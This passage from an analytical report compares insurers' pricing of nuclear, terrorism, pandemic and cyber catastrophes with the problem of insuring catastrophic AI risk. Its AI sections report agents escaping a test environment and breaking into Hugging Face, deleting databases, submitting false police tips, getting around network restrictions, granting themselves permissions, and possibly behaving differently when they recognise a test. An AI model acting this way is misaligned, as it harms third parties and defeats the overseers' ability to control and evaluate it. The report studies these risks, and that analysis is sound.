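McClure calculated that if no large losses occurred, the discount would grow to about 16% in 1975 and more than 30% in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident.

The plant's operators had $300 million of property insurance, the most the pools sold, according to a letter from the NRC. The pools lost the full amount, as a senior underwriter at ANI confirmed in PropertyCasualty360's *New Dawn For Nuclear Insurers?* (2001). The pools also paid liability claims.

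According to Chernick and colleagues, the pools had earned $242 million in property premiums between 1957 and 1979, less than the amount of this one claim. The claim alone brought their loss ratio to 124%, compared with 32% at the end of 1971. The earlier figure was accurate, but 13 years without a disaster could not show whether the premiums were enough to pay for one.

If McClure's formula had still applied unchanged and normal losses had been as expected, the Three Mile Island accident would have left every plant's rate about 47% above the standard, no matter how well the plant was run.

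The loss was small for the insurance industry as a whole. Chernick and colleagues considered a full payment under both the property and liability policies in 1980, with half reinsured abroad. The other half, $230 million, would have been only about 4% of the yearly profits of a group of American insurers. Most of the insurers' annual reports they checked for 1979 barely mentioned the accident. Insurers could badly misjudge the risk without serious financial harm because they had shared it widely and limited what they would pay. The owner had less protection, since 1981 estimates put the cleanup at around $1 billion, more than three times the policy limit.

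### Engineering models and near misses

Engineers can estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened by breaking it into smaller failures that have happened. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years, its backup generator fails to start one time in 100, and the plant's last cooling system fails one time in 20. If these failures are independent, all three will happen together once in 20,000 years on average.

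The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. If one in 200 power failures comes with a flood that disables both the generator and the cooling system, the rate rises to about once in 1,800 years. An engineer who left out floods would underestimate the rate by a factor of 11, even with perfect data on every component.

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, often called the Rasmussen report. It put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with a range from five times lower to five times higher. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later warned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission against using such estimates as the sole or primary basis for its decisions, because there were so few real accidents to check them against.

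Near misses provide more data. For each event in which equipment or operators failed, the NRC's analysts estimate the chance that it would have damaged the core. If a group of reactors has ten such events in 100 reactor-years, each with a 1% chance of core damage, the implied rate is one core-damage accident in 1,000 reactor-years.

*Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor, 1992) covers this work for events between 1969 and 1990. A few events accounted for most of the risk. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant made up 93% of the total for 1975, and a failure of backup cooling water at Rancho Seco made up 86% for 1978. Nothing that serious happened in the 1980s, although minor near misses continued at about the same rate.

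This approach can also help show which precautions work. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required better backup cooling, including at least one set of pumps that did not depend on the plant's alternating-current power. Taylor reports that these systems became between 5 and 100 times more reliable. Engineers can start a pump hundreds of times and count the failures, so they can learn whether a new design is better without waiting for a meltdown. An insurer could use the same evidence to set a coverage condition or a discount.

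Accident rates estimated from near misses depend on judgments about what would have happened next. INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspection body, concluded that one such study had overestimated the frequency of severe core damage thirtyfold, according to a letter from the NRC (1983). INPO's analysis included reactor-years up to 1982 but left out near misses from 1979 onward, which would automatically lower the rate. INPO also assumed that improvements made since the Three Mile Island accident would work as expected.

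### Judgment, extra charges and policy limits

The first nuclear insurers had even less evidence to work from. Butler, in *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard* (1959), reports that some experts thought the chance of a serious accident at a large reactor was too uncertain to quantify, while others suggested figures between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion per year. Estimates of the property damage from a complete meltdown ranged from about $500,000 to $7 billion. Multiplying probability by damage gives an average annual loss per reactor of anywhere from a twentieth of a cent to $70,000.

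A policy limit removes much of this uncertainty for the insurer. The pools offered at most $60 million of liability cover, so even at the most pessimistic odds their average loss was only $600 a year. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the law barred claims beyond that.

The pools still could not know how often they would have to pay, but they knew the most they could lose. Before they formed, insurers considered a $5 million liability limit large, and Butler guesses that the whole world market could have offered no more than about $20 million on one risk. The pools' original $60 million would be nearly $700 million at 2025 prices, more than ANI's current limit of $500 million. After decades of experience, the insurers risk less on each site in real terms than they did at the start.

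Insurers may also charge extra because they don't know the odds. Economists call this extra charge a loading for ambiguity. Suppose an insurer thinks the yearly chance of a $100 million loss is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. Averaging the two gives an expected loss of $55,000 a year. A cautious insurer might instead charge $100,000, the expected loss at the higher chance, so the loading would be $45,000.

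A loading, like any other part of the premium, encourages care only if the insurer reduces it for safer owners. A policy limit caps the insurer's loss but doesn't make the plant safer.

### Did insurers predict core damage better than engineers?

Trout cites nuclear insurance as evidence that insurers can price rare catastrophes. He says a 1981 study found that premiums implied core damage about once in 400 reactor-years. He puts this at two orders of magnitude more often than the Rasmussen report's 1 in 20,000, though the difference is fiftyfold. He also says a 1992 study showed that the insurers were more accurate. The problems in how he uses the two studies are more serious than the arithmetic error.

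The 1981 study is the one by Chernick and colleagues. They worked backward from the premium to the accident rate that would justify it. In simplified form:

Yearly chance of a full-limit loss = premium × (1 − expense share) × share of losses from full-limit accidents ÷ policy limit

A property policy with a $300 million limit cost between $1 million and $1.75 million in 1981. If expenses took 30% of the premium and full-limit accidents caused 75% of losses, the formula gives a full-limit accident rate between 1 in 571 and 1 in 327. Chernick and colleagues adjusted this for investment income and rising policy limits, made a similar calculation for liability insurance, and settled on about 1 in 400, with extreme estimates of 1 in 750 and 1 in 200. Premiums at the two industry mutuals were consistent with rates from 1 in 2,173 to 1 in 64, because a mutual can collect retrospective premiums after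 an accident, so it doesn't have to charge the full expected cost in advance.

These were premiums for 1981, two years after Three Mile Island. By then, American light-water reactors had had one such accident in 517 reactor-years, or one in 416 counting only the larger reactors. Anyone could have reached a figure close to 1 in 400 from that record by simple division, so the premiums are not evidence that insurers had foreseen the accident.

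The figure is also for a very large insurance loss, not core damage. An accident could contaminate a plant badly enough to use up its property insurance without melting the core. Chernick and colleagues point out that the Rasmussen report itself assumed major property damage to be much more likely than the accidents it studied. Part of the fiftyfold gap may therefore come from comparing different events.

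Premiums also include more than the expected loss. The calculation subtracts expenses, but it could miss an extra charge for bearing an uncertain risk. Chernick and colleagues saw no obvious need for such a charge but could not rule it out. An unnoticed charge of 10% would make the implied accident rate 10% too high. But a modest charge cannot explain the whole gap. By their calculation, the Rasmussen rate would justify a liability premium of about $12,700 per reactor, even if every core melt used up the policy limit, while the average premium was $380,000.

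Evidence from before the accident is more useful. Chernick and colleagues cite a 1973 estimate by Herbert Denenberg, a Pennsylvania insurance commissioner, who used liability premiums to infer an accident rate of 1 in 1,700. They doubt his method because it relied on the price of the last million dollars of coverage. Owners had to buy the full amount, so that price might have meant little to the insurer.

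Under McClure's formula, the pools set aside about a third of their premiums for excess losses, or $3.8 million a year at the 1971 level. That was enough to pay for one $100 million accident every 25 years across all the plants they insured. Insurers therefore charged as if a disaster was a real possibility, though the amount partly reflected caution.

Taylor's 1992 memo never mentions insurers or premiums. Taylor found that the probability of core damage had fallen since the 1970s, but warned that the estimates of its actual level have "large uncertainties". The memo therefore cannot show whether the insurers or the Rasmussen report came closer to the true probability.

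The accident itself is better evidence against the Rasmussen report. The table shows the probability of at least one accident in 517 reactor-years at each rate.

| Accident rate per reactor-year | Where it comes from | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | Rasmussen report, best estimate | 2.6% |
| 1 in 4,000 | Rasmussen report, top of its range | 12% |
| 1 in 1,700 | Premiums before the accident (Denenberg) | 26% |
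| 1 in 400 | Premiums after the accident (Chernick and colleagues) | 73% |

Three Mile Island would have been surprising if the Rasmussen report's best estimate was right, and much less surprising if Denenberg's rate was. Insurers set the premiums in the bottom row after the accident, so those premiums don't count as a forecast of it.

Later experience also suggests that 1 in 400 is too high. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core melt, whereas a rate of 1 in 400 would have produced about ten. The 3/n rule now puts the rate below about 1 in 1,300, at least for plants with the improvements made after 1979. That upper bound is still 15 times the Rasmussen estimate, so the record cannot confirm that estimate either.

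A weaker version of Trout's broader claim holds. Nuclear insurers probably gave more weight to the risk of a disaster than the Rasmussen report did, and they stayed in business when one happened. They succeeded at setting an average price, but that does not show that their premiums made any reactor safer.

### Terrorism before and after 2001

Before September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra cost, according to Trout. Earlier attacks had caused losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars, but insurers kept including it. The attacks of September 11 then cost insurers $32.5 billion, more than any previous event. Many insurers responded by excluding terrorism or raising prices sharply. Chicago's O'Hare airport paid over 275 times as much per dollar of coverage as before.

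The danger to O'Hare could hardly have grown 275-fold in a few weeks, so at least one of the two prices must have been badly wrong. Even the higher price would have given airports a reason to install better barriers only if insurers had lowered it for those that did.

Insurers have since turned to catastrophe models, computer programs that simulate thousands of possible events and calculate what each would cost the insurer under a given set of policies. Insurers use similar models for hurricanes, where they can compare the results with a long record of storms. Terrorism models depend more on judgment because attackers can avoid protected targets. Trout reports that underwriters consider these models very uncertain but better than nothing. He also finds evidence that prices for terrorism insurance differ between sectors, but this difference does not show that insurers can tell a careful owner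 from a careless one in the same sector.

### Pandemic losses

Life insurers came through the COVID-19 pandemic fairly well. They had records of past epidemics and models of how diseases spread, and European rules already required them to hold capital against a pandemic.

Insurers that covered businesses for lost income did much worse. They had not foreseen long lockdowns, and records of deaths in past epidemics were little help in estimating how long a government would close restaurants. Many also thought their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise. Cyber insurers had unexpected claims too, as criminals exploited public fear and the security weaknesses that came with the sudden move to working from home.

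Trout concludes that insurers do well with "known unknowns", risks they recognize but cannot measure exactly, and fail with "unknown unknowns", risks they never considered. The distinction is reasonable, but it is easier to apply after the event. Insurers had already paid for several terrorist attacks before 2001, and many business insurers had considered pandemics and believed their policies excluded them. In both cases, insurers knew the event could happen but misjudged how large the loss could be or whether their policies covered it.

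### Cyber catastrophes

Trout's best recent example of successful pricing is cyber insurance. Two global attacks in 2017 caused large insured losses, about $60 million from WannaCry and $3 billion from NotPetya, but cyber insurers' loss ratio that year was 32.4%, lower than in previous years. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. It cost insurers an estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion, but early reports showed no large rise in premiums.

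These figures are less reassuring than they look because they leave out cyber losses claimed under other kinds of policy. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion for the NotPetya cyberattack under its property insurance, so the cyber loss ratio did not include that claim. Cyber insurers also exclude many catastrophes or set low limits for them, as Trout acknowledges. An insurer that does this can make steady profits without having priced catastrophes correctly.

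Loss ratios are a poor test of catastrophe pricing. Suppose an insurer charges $1 million a year for a risk with a 1% yearly chance of a $200 million loss. The premium is half the expected loss, but the insurer has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim.

Cyber loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and insurers quickly raised their premiums. Trout attributes the rise in losses to the pandemic and counts it as a failure to price pandemics. That may be right, but it removes the two worst years from the cyber record, even though insurers have to pay for a cyberattack whether or not a pandemic made it easier.

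No cyberattack has yet tested the estimates for a true catastrophe. In one 2023 model, insured American losses exceed $30 billion, ten times the cost of NotPetya, only once in 250 years on average. Trout thinks different estimates may agree to within a factor of ten once they measure the same thing. Even then, one estimate could imply a premium of $10,000 and another a premium of $100,000.

Having more customers does not solve this problem if they all depend on the same technology. Cyber catastrophes cause correlated losses, meaning that one event harms many policyholders at once. If 10,000 insured companies use the same cloud provider for a year without a major failure, the insurer has one year of evidence about that failure, not 10,000. After 20 such years, the insurer could conclude from the 3/n rule only that the yearly chance of a major failure is below 15%.

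## What insurers lack for catastrophic AI risk

No AI system has yet caused a disaster on the scale of a reactor meltdown, but the companies building the most advanced systems say one could. In documents published in October 2026 for its initial public offering, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. People could use a model to develop weapons or attack computer networks, or a model could take harmful actions that nobody asked for.

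AI also causes smaller losses, such as those from a chatbot's wrong answers. Insurers find a risk easiest to price when it has caused many past losses, stays much the same from year to year, strikes policyholders independently, has causes that investigators can trace, and can cause only limited damage at once. The table applies these five requirements to both catastrophic and smaller losses.

| Requirement | A chatbot's wrong answers | An AI catastrophe |
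|---|---|---|
| Enough past events | Thousands, in use and in tests | None |
| A stable hazard | No, but insurers can test each new model | No, and tests may miss the danger |
| Independent losses | Partly, since many firms use the same models | No |
| Traceable causes | Usually | Uncertain |
| A bounded loss | Yes | Only if a policy or a law sets a limit |

Insurers can sell cover for a risk that fails some of these tests. Nuclear insurers started with almost no accident data, but policy limits capped what they could lose.

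### Ordinary AI losses

Air Canada had to honor a discount that its customer-service chatbot had invented. The engineering firm Arup lost £20 million when employees approved a transfer during a video call with AI-generated copies of their colleagues. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, describes both cases and a lawsuit in which a Minnesota solar company seeks more than $110 million from Google over allegedly false statements in an AI-written search summary.

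An insurer can estimate some of these losses by testing the system. Suppose a company's chatbot gives 50 wrong answers in 10,000 test conversations, and each wrong answer costs $200 on average. If the chatbot handles 100,000 conversations a year, the expected loss is $100,000, and the test is large enough to put the figure between about $72,000 and $128,000. When the company changes the chatbot, the insurer can repeat the test.

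Claims and lawsuits are also building up. A report by Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, cites more than 700 American lawsuits between 2020 and 2025 over generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The MIT AI Risk Initiative recorded 179 AI incidents in 2023 and 453 in 2025, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026), which summarizes a report by the insurer Allianz. Allianz says the cases it is tracking could easily cost insurers about $100 million in total. These cases will give insurers more data, but insurers can't tell from the counts alone whether AI is becoming riskier, because far more businesses now use it.

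Most of this evidence concerns losses very different from a catastrophe. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that misinformation dominates recorded incidents and intellectual property disputes dominate lawsuits. An insurer could become very good at pricing these risks without learning how often an AI system will help someone release a dangerous virus.

### Twenty-five firm-years without a catastrophe

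If five leading developers have each operated for five years without a catastrophe, insurers have 25 firm-years of data. Under the 3/n rule, each developer's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is then below about 12%, with 95% confidence. The true chance could be far lower, but the record is too short to show it. To lower the bound to 1 in 1,000, insurers would need 3,000 firm-years without a catastrophe, which would take five developers 600 years.

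The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that insures AI, estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC has an interest in a high estimate. If the estimate is right, the record is consistent with an expected loss per developer of anywhere from almost nothing to $12 billion a year. A developer would probably refuse to pay a premium near the top of that range, and the first claim might bankrupt an insurer that charged one near the bottom.

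### Records that go out of date

The 12% bound assumes that the risk stays constant, which is unlikely when developers keep replacing their models. Suppose each of the five developers releases a new model every six months, and each model differs so much from the last that only its own record counts. The developers would then have at most 2.5 relevant firm-years between them. By the 3/n rule, that record could not rule out a rate of one catastrophe per developer per year.

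This is an extreme assumption, because a new model usually has much in common with the one before it. But Anthropic warns that training can give a model abilities nobody planned, and that the company might discover them only once customers are using it, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. CBS News reports that if AI systems take over more of the work of building their successors, Anthropic expects that flaws could pass from one model to the next and that it might not have time to evaluate each model.

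Zurich North America says it already struggles to assess AI risks because the technology changes quickly and companies cannot always identify everything their employees use it for, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*, a Romanian summary of a CNBC report. The Michigan tank insurers had a much easier job because a steel tank's age and construction predicted leaks for decades.

One solution is to insure a particular model instead of the whole company. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. A developer that wanted cover for a new model would have to show it to the insurer first, and the insurer could then ask for changes before release. But the insurer would have little power to insist on them if the policy was small compared with what the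 developer could earn by releasing on time.

### Thousands of policyholders and one model

Suppose an insurer sells $1 million of cover to each of 10,000 businesses, and each has a 1% chance each year of claiming the full amount. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million a year and rarely more than $130 million. But suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, which fails once in 100 years on average and causes every business to claim the full amount. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the model fails.

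According to aicentral, Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. He considers a fault in a widely used model much harder to insure, because it could lead to thousands of claims at once. Many AI systems also share training data, cloud services and data centers, according to Allianz. RAND identifies five ways AI losses could accumulate across different kinds of insurance, so an insurer that limits its exposure in cyber policies might still face claims from the same failure under several other types of policy.

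Shared models also limit what an insurer can do about safety. A business that buys AI from another company can supervise how its employees use the model, but it cannot fix the model. The insurer of those 10,000 businesses has a strong interest in the developer's safety work but may have no contractual right to inspect it.

### Tracing a loss to a developer

In July 2026, AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an article by the London law firm Stewarts, considers who would pay for such an attack. The victim's cyber policy would typically cover unauthorized access to its systems, whoever or whatever was responsible. The developer's liability policy would generally pay only if someone showed that the developer had done something wrong.

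The cost could therefore fall on the victim's insurer, which has no influence over the developer. That insurer could sue the developer to get its money back, but it would have to prove that the developer caused the harm and perhaps that it was at fault. If such lawsuits recovered 30% of the harm on average, preventing $100 million of harm would save the developer and its own insurer only $30 million.

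Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that opaque models and long supply chains make it hard for victims to prove what went wrong and which company was responsible. For example, a medical chatbot might come from a firm in Southeast Asia that had adapted an American company's model. The law is also unsettled. Section 230, a 1996 American law, largely shields websites from liability for what their users post. It may protect AI companies less because their models help create the content, according to a Moody's report cited in the Hindustan Times article *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

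According to IT-Online, poor attribution also makes it impossible to calculate a reliable loss ratio for AI, because insurers may record AI losses as cyber, crime or product liability claims. Deaths are similarly hard to attribute. An analyst at the research firm Gartner expects AI to have played some part in more than 2,000 deaths worldwide by the end of 2026, but the forecast, reported by Digi24, includes deaths that AI did not directly cause.

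### What the intrusions of 2026 add

The Hugging Face attack was one of several incidents that leading developers have disclosed since July 2026. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* mentions agents that broke into real companies during security tests, deleted company databases and submitted false police tips. Anthropic says in its share-offering documents that models have also got around network restrictions and given themselves extra permissions, according to Bloomberg Law.

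Insurers now know from these incidents that an AI agent can leave its test environment and break into other people's computers, which is how some imagined catastrophes begin. They still don't know how often such an intrusion would grow into a disaster.

Suppose an insurer treated ten serious AI intrusions in a year as near misses, the way nuclear analysts treat equipment failures. The result would depend almost entirely on a number that no one has measured:

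| Chance that one intrusion becomes a catastrophe | Implied rate of catastrophes |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | One in 10 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | One in 1,000 years |
| 1 in 1 million | One in 100,000 years |

Nuclear analysts can narrow the range because they know which backup equipment still worked and how reliable it is. To do the same for an AI intrusion, an analyst would have to know what the agent would have done next and what would have stopped it.

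The number of intrusions is uncertain too, because developers can disclose only those they notice. A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more intrusions than a developer that hardly looks. If insurers based premiums on the number of reported intrusions, they would repeat a serious flaw in workers' compensation experience rating, which lets employers save money by hiding injuries. A discount for good monitoring would be safer, at least if an outside inspector could check that the monitoring worked.

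### Exclusions and what the filings count

Many American insurers use standard policy wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. In July 2025, ISO published optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise out of generative AI, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The insurer Berkley wrote its own exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professionals. It applies to claims "based on, arising out of, or attributable to" the use of AI, according to *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (Childress, 2026).

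By July 31, 2026, state records contained 4,078 filings of generative AI exclusions, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 were in force. These figures come from the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage and cover several kinds of business insurance in 49 states and the District of Columbia (Rosanes, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). The same insurer can file in many states, so there are far fewer insurers than filings.

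A filing also doesn't mean that an insurer uses the exclusion. Insurers often file a form to have the option of using it later, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, a guide from Big “I”, a trade association for insurance agents. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had no plans to use its exclusions. A Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

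Big “I” reports that about 40% of the generative AI exclusions insurers filed in early 2026 were for umbrella and excess policies. These policies pay when a company's ordinary liability cover runs out, so insurers seem to be protecting themselves first against the largest claims.

For now, most AI cover is "silent", meaning the policy neither includes nor excludes AI. Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in this category, according to Hindustan Times. The broker Marsh has told leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it will recommend other insurers to its clients. Marsh represents companies that buy insurance, and its job would be harder if cover disappeared.

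An exclusion makes a policyholder more careful only if the policyholder can afford the loss and can prevent it. A builder who asks an AI system for a cost estimate can check the answer, but cannot make the system more accurate. Rosanes notes that under the broadest ISO form, the builder could lose cover for a later claim even if AI did only a small part of the work. Careful and careless users would both be uninsured, and either might be tempted to hide their use of AI.

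More selective exclusions could work better. The analysts cited by Big "I" expect some insurers to restore cover for AI use that a company discloses and an outsider can audit. This coverage condition would reward the company for keeping records instead of hiding its use of AI.

### Policies based on simulated tests

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re insures errors by AI models for up to $50 million. Cowbell has announced a policy, available from January 2027, that covers small and medium-sized American businesses if their AI agents exceed their authority or act without approval. AIUC, co-founded by former Anthropic employee Rune Kvist, has backing from the Lloyd's of London insurance market. It also publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that auditors can use to assess companies.

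Insurers often base these policies on simulated tests of how frequently the AI makes mistakes, which Hindustan Times describes as a de facto audit of the technology. These tests suit the chatbot in the earlier example but reveal much less about rare disasters. Suppose a model carries out 100 million tasks a year, and one task in a billion would set off a catastrophe. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is then about 10%. To show that the rate was no higher than one in a billion, a tester would need about 3 billion tasks without a failure, or 30 years of the model's normal work.

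Testers can learn more by creating dangerous situations on purpose. They could leave a password where an agent might find it and count how often the agent misuses it, much as engineers test a backup pump. But an AI model, unlike a pump, may behave differently when it is being tested. Anthropic's prospectus says models' possible awareness of its evaluations creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". If a model behaved well only when it recognized a test, the insurer would give the policyholder an unjustified discount.

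An insurer can make certification to AIUC's standard a condition of coverage, but certification is useful for safety only if companies that pass have fewer losses than they would have had without it. A few years of claims might show whether it reduces losses from ordinary errors, but even decades of claims probably would not show whether it reduces losses from catastrophes.

Insurance policies can also exclude the AI systems that worry people most. Bloomberg Law reports that some don't cover "black-box" systems, whose behavior the policyholder cannot explain. Anthropic acknowledges that developers can't fully control what a model will do, so such an exclusion might apply to nearly every advanced model.

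### How much cover a developer can buy

In October 2025, OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which relays a Financial Times report. That would cover 0.3% of a $100 billion catastrophe. It would also fall short of the largest ordinary claims, such as the $1.5 billion settlement that Anthropic had agreed to and was partly paying with its own money.

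Anthropic warns in its share-offering documents that no single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, the National Law Review reports. Companies selling shares have good reason to list every conceivable risk, because shareholders may sue over one they omitted. The warning is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but other accounts support the point about capacity. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that big developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. He would benefit from strong demand, but the small limits on existing policies suggest he is right that cover on that scale is unavailable.

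Small policies have little effect on a developer's incentive to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose an accident would do $1 trillion of harm, and the developer could pay $200 billion before going bankrupt. A safety program that cut the yearly chance of the accident from 1% to 0.5% would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year.

| Insurance | Developer's yearly gain from the safety program |
|---|---|
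| None | $1 billion |
| $50 million policy, fixed premium | $1 billion |
| $50 million policy, premium follows the risk | $1 billion plus $250,000 |
| $1 trillion policy, premium follows the risk | $5 billion |

The $50 million policy creates no moral hazard for this accident, because the developer would lose everything with or without it. The policy also adds little incentive to prevent the accident, since the largest fair discount for the safety program is $250,000. If an accident did only $50 million of damage, the same policy would cover all of it. With a fixed premium, the developer's only financial reason to prevent that accident would be the damage to its reputation.

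Whether insurance would help also depends on how much a developer could pay by itself. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* cites media reports that put Anthropic's possible value at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. A company worth that much could pay a $100 million claim and might survive a $100 billion one. But much of its value depends on investors' hopes for future profits, and those hopes could collapse after a disaster. The case for using insurance to make up for a developer's lack of assets is therefore weak for medium-sized accidents at the richest developers, but strong for smaller developers and for the very largest accidents.

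### Trout's proposal for compulsory cover

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed applying the nuclear industry's liability system to AI. Developers would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, so victims would not have to work out how to divide the blame between the developer and its customers. The law would cap the developer's liability and require it to carry insurance.

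He argued that a liability cap wouldn't necessarily make developers less careful, because a bankrupt company can't pay unlimited damages anyway. The cap should be well above what the developer could pay on its own. Above some level, such as $200 billion, he expected more liability to make developers do less work on AI without making that work any safer.

Compulsory premiums are also meant to correct developers' over-optimism. The developer that most underestimates the danger will spend the least time on precautions and may therefore get ahead of its rivals. A premium makes its managers pay now for a disaster they do not expect. This helps only if the insurer judges the danger better than the developer does, or at least charges for its own uncertainty.

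In his later article, Trout favors a narrow insurance requirement with high limits over a broad one with low limits. It would make a few major developers insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers, would sell the cover. Developers could not satisfy the law by setting up their own private insurers, called captives, because then no outsider would have money at risk. This rule would matter in practice because OpenAI has considered a form of self-insurance using investors' money.

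Unlike competing insurers, a single insurer would collect the full benefit of any safety research it paid for. Trout acknowledges that such an insurer is unlikely to appear unless the government intervenes. He now works for AIUC, which could gain from compulsory AI insurance. However, he made the basic proposal in 2024 as an independent researcher, and he says AIUC did not fund the later article.

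### Could developers insure one another?

If five equal developers formed a mutual insurer, a $100 billion accident at one would cost each of the others $20 billion, so they would have a strong reason to inspect it. But they are direct competitors, unlike most of the utilities that own America's nuclear plants. A developer might refuse to open its unreleased models to inspectors who answer partly to its rivals, and the rivals might vote for safety rules that slow it down. Independent inspectors bound to secrecy could reduce both problems.

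Raising the money would be harder. If each of the five developers paid $1 billion a year, the mutual would need 20 years to collect $100 billion, ignoring investment income. It could charge retrospective premiums to cover the shortfall, as the nuclear scheme would after a severe accident, but that scheme spreads the cost across 95 reactors rather than five developers. One AI disaster could also drive customers and investors away from all five, so they might be least able to pay when the premiums came due. Trout himself describes how an "AI Three Mile Island" could damage the whole industry's reputation.

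If Congress required AI developers to carry $100 billion of cover, they would have to stop work until an insurer could supply it, which none can today. People who think advanced AI is extremely dangerous may welcome that result, but the requirement would then function as a ban. A requirement limited to the cover insurers can sell today would hardly change developers' incentives.

Trout expects insurers to estimate catastrophic risk with models of how accidents happen, as nuclear insurers do, because past losses will never provide enough data. This is reasonable in principle, but the nuclear models depend on thousands of tests of individual parts. Nuclear insurers also mainly reinforced the work of others, including a government regulator that licenses plants. AI developers in the United States do not need a comparable license. Trout says insurance would not fully replace regulation, and the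 nuclear evidence suggests insurance might achieve little without it.

### Required controls, written warnings and near misses

Cyber insurers have struggled to find controls that reduce losses, and Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that AI insurers would succeed. AI insurers will have to choose their requirements before they know which ones prevent accidents.

Their concern about written records applies to a recent American proposal. In 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on safety controls. The venture capitalist David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurance could help enforce it. According to Hindustan Times, he said an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover a company's directors if staff had reported a safety problem internally under the agreement. The threat might persuade directors to fix the problem, but it might also persuade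 them to keep it from being written down, which would leave both the company and its insurer knowing less.

Strict liability would remove part of this temptation but would not help with an accident too large for anyone to pay for. In a 2024 article on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that reveal such a danger. Suppose an AI intrusion did $1 million of damage but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion. The expected harm from the larger accident was $100 million, so damages of that size would make the developer pay for the risk even though the disaster did not happen.

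This approach makes the developer pay while it still has the money, so its insurer would gain from preventing near misses. But a court would need the same probability estimate that insurers lack. If the chance was really 1 in 1 million, the right additional payment would be $100,000, a thousand times less.

### Government money and moral hazard

Some people in the industry want the government to pay for losses that exceed what private insurers can cover. Governments already do this for other risks, and Trout also expects they would need to reinsure AI losses too large for the private market. Tran notes that states have often been the reinsurer of last resort for nuclear accidents, but questions whether taxpayers should support private AI companies in the same way when the public benefit is less clear.

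The effect on safety depends on whose losses the government pays. The developer that could pay $200 billion towards a $1 trillion accident still gains $1 billion a year from the safety program if the government compensates victims only after the developer has paid all it can. If the law instead limits the developer's liability to $50 billion and the government pays the rest, the gain drops to $250 million a year. The liability limit therefore creates moral hazard, while compensating victims for what the developer can't pay does not, at least until the developer starts to expect a bailout for itself.

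The government could charge developers a premium for its help, and charge safer developers less. It would then have to judge how dangerous each developer was, the same problem that led private insurers to set such low coverage limits. But it could demand access that a private insurer could not, such as the right to inspect a model before release.

Congress has not settled who should bear these losses. In October 2026, Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reported that competing proposals were unlikely to advance soon. Some people in government and the industry oppose any liability shield for developers because they think the threat of liability makes developers manage their risks.

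### Safety spending

It is not known whether insurance has changed how much any leading developer spends on safety. Anthropic describes safety work as "resource-intensive" in its draft prospectus but gives no figure for it there. The company has said separately that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work during a sample week in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times. A figure for one week cannot show whether insurance changed the company's spending, and it excludes salaries and the cost of delaying a release.

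Premium discounts are unlikely to have a large effect under current policy limits, because a developer that expects to raise as much as $100 billion from investors would hardly notice a discount of $250,000 a year. Insurers may have more influence through their tests, because a failed test could worry customers and regulators even if the premium stayed the same. To measure that influence, researchers would need to know what developers changed after an insurer tested their models and whether similar uninsured developers made the same changes.
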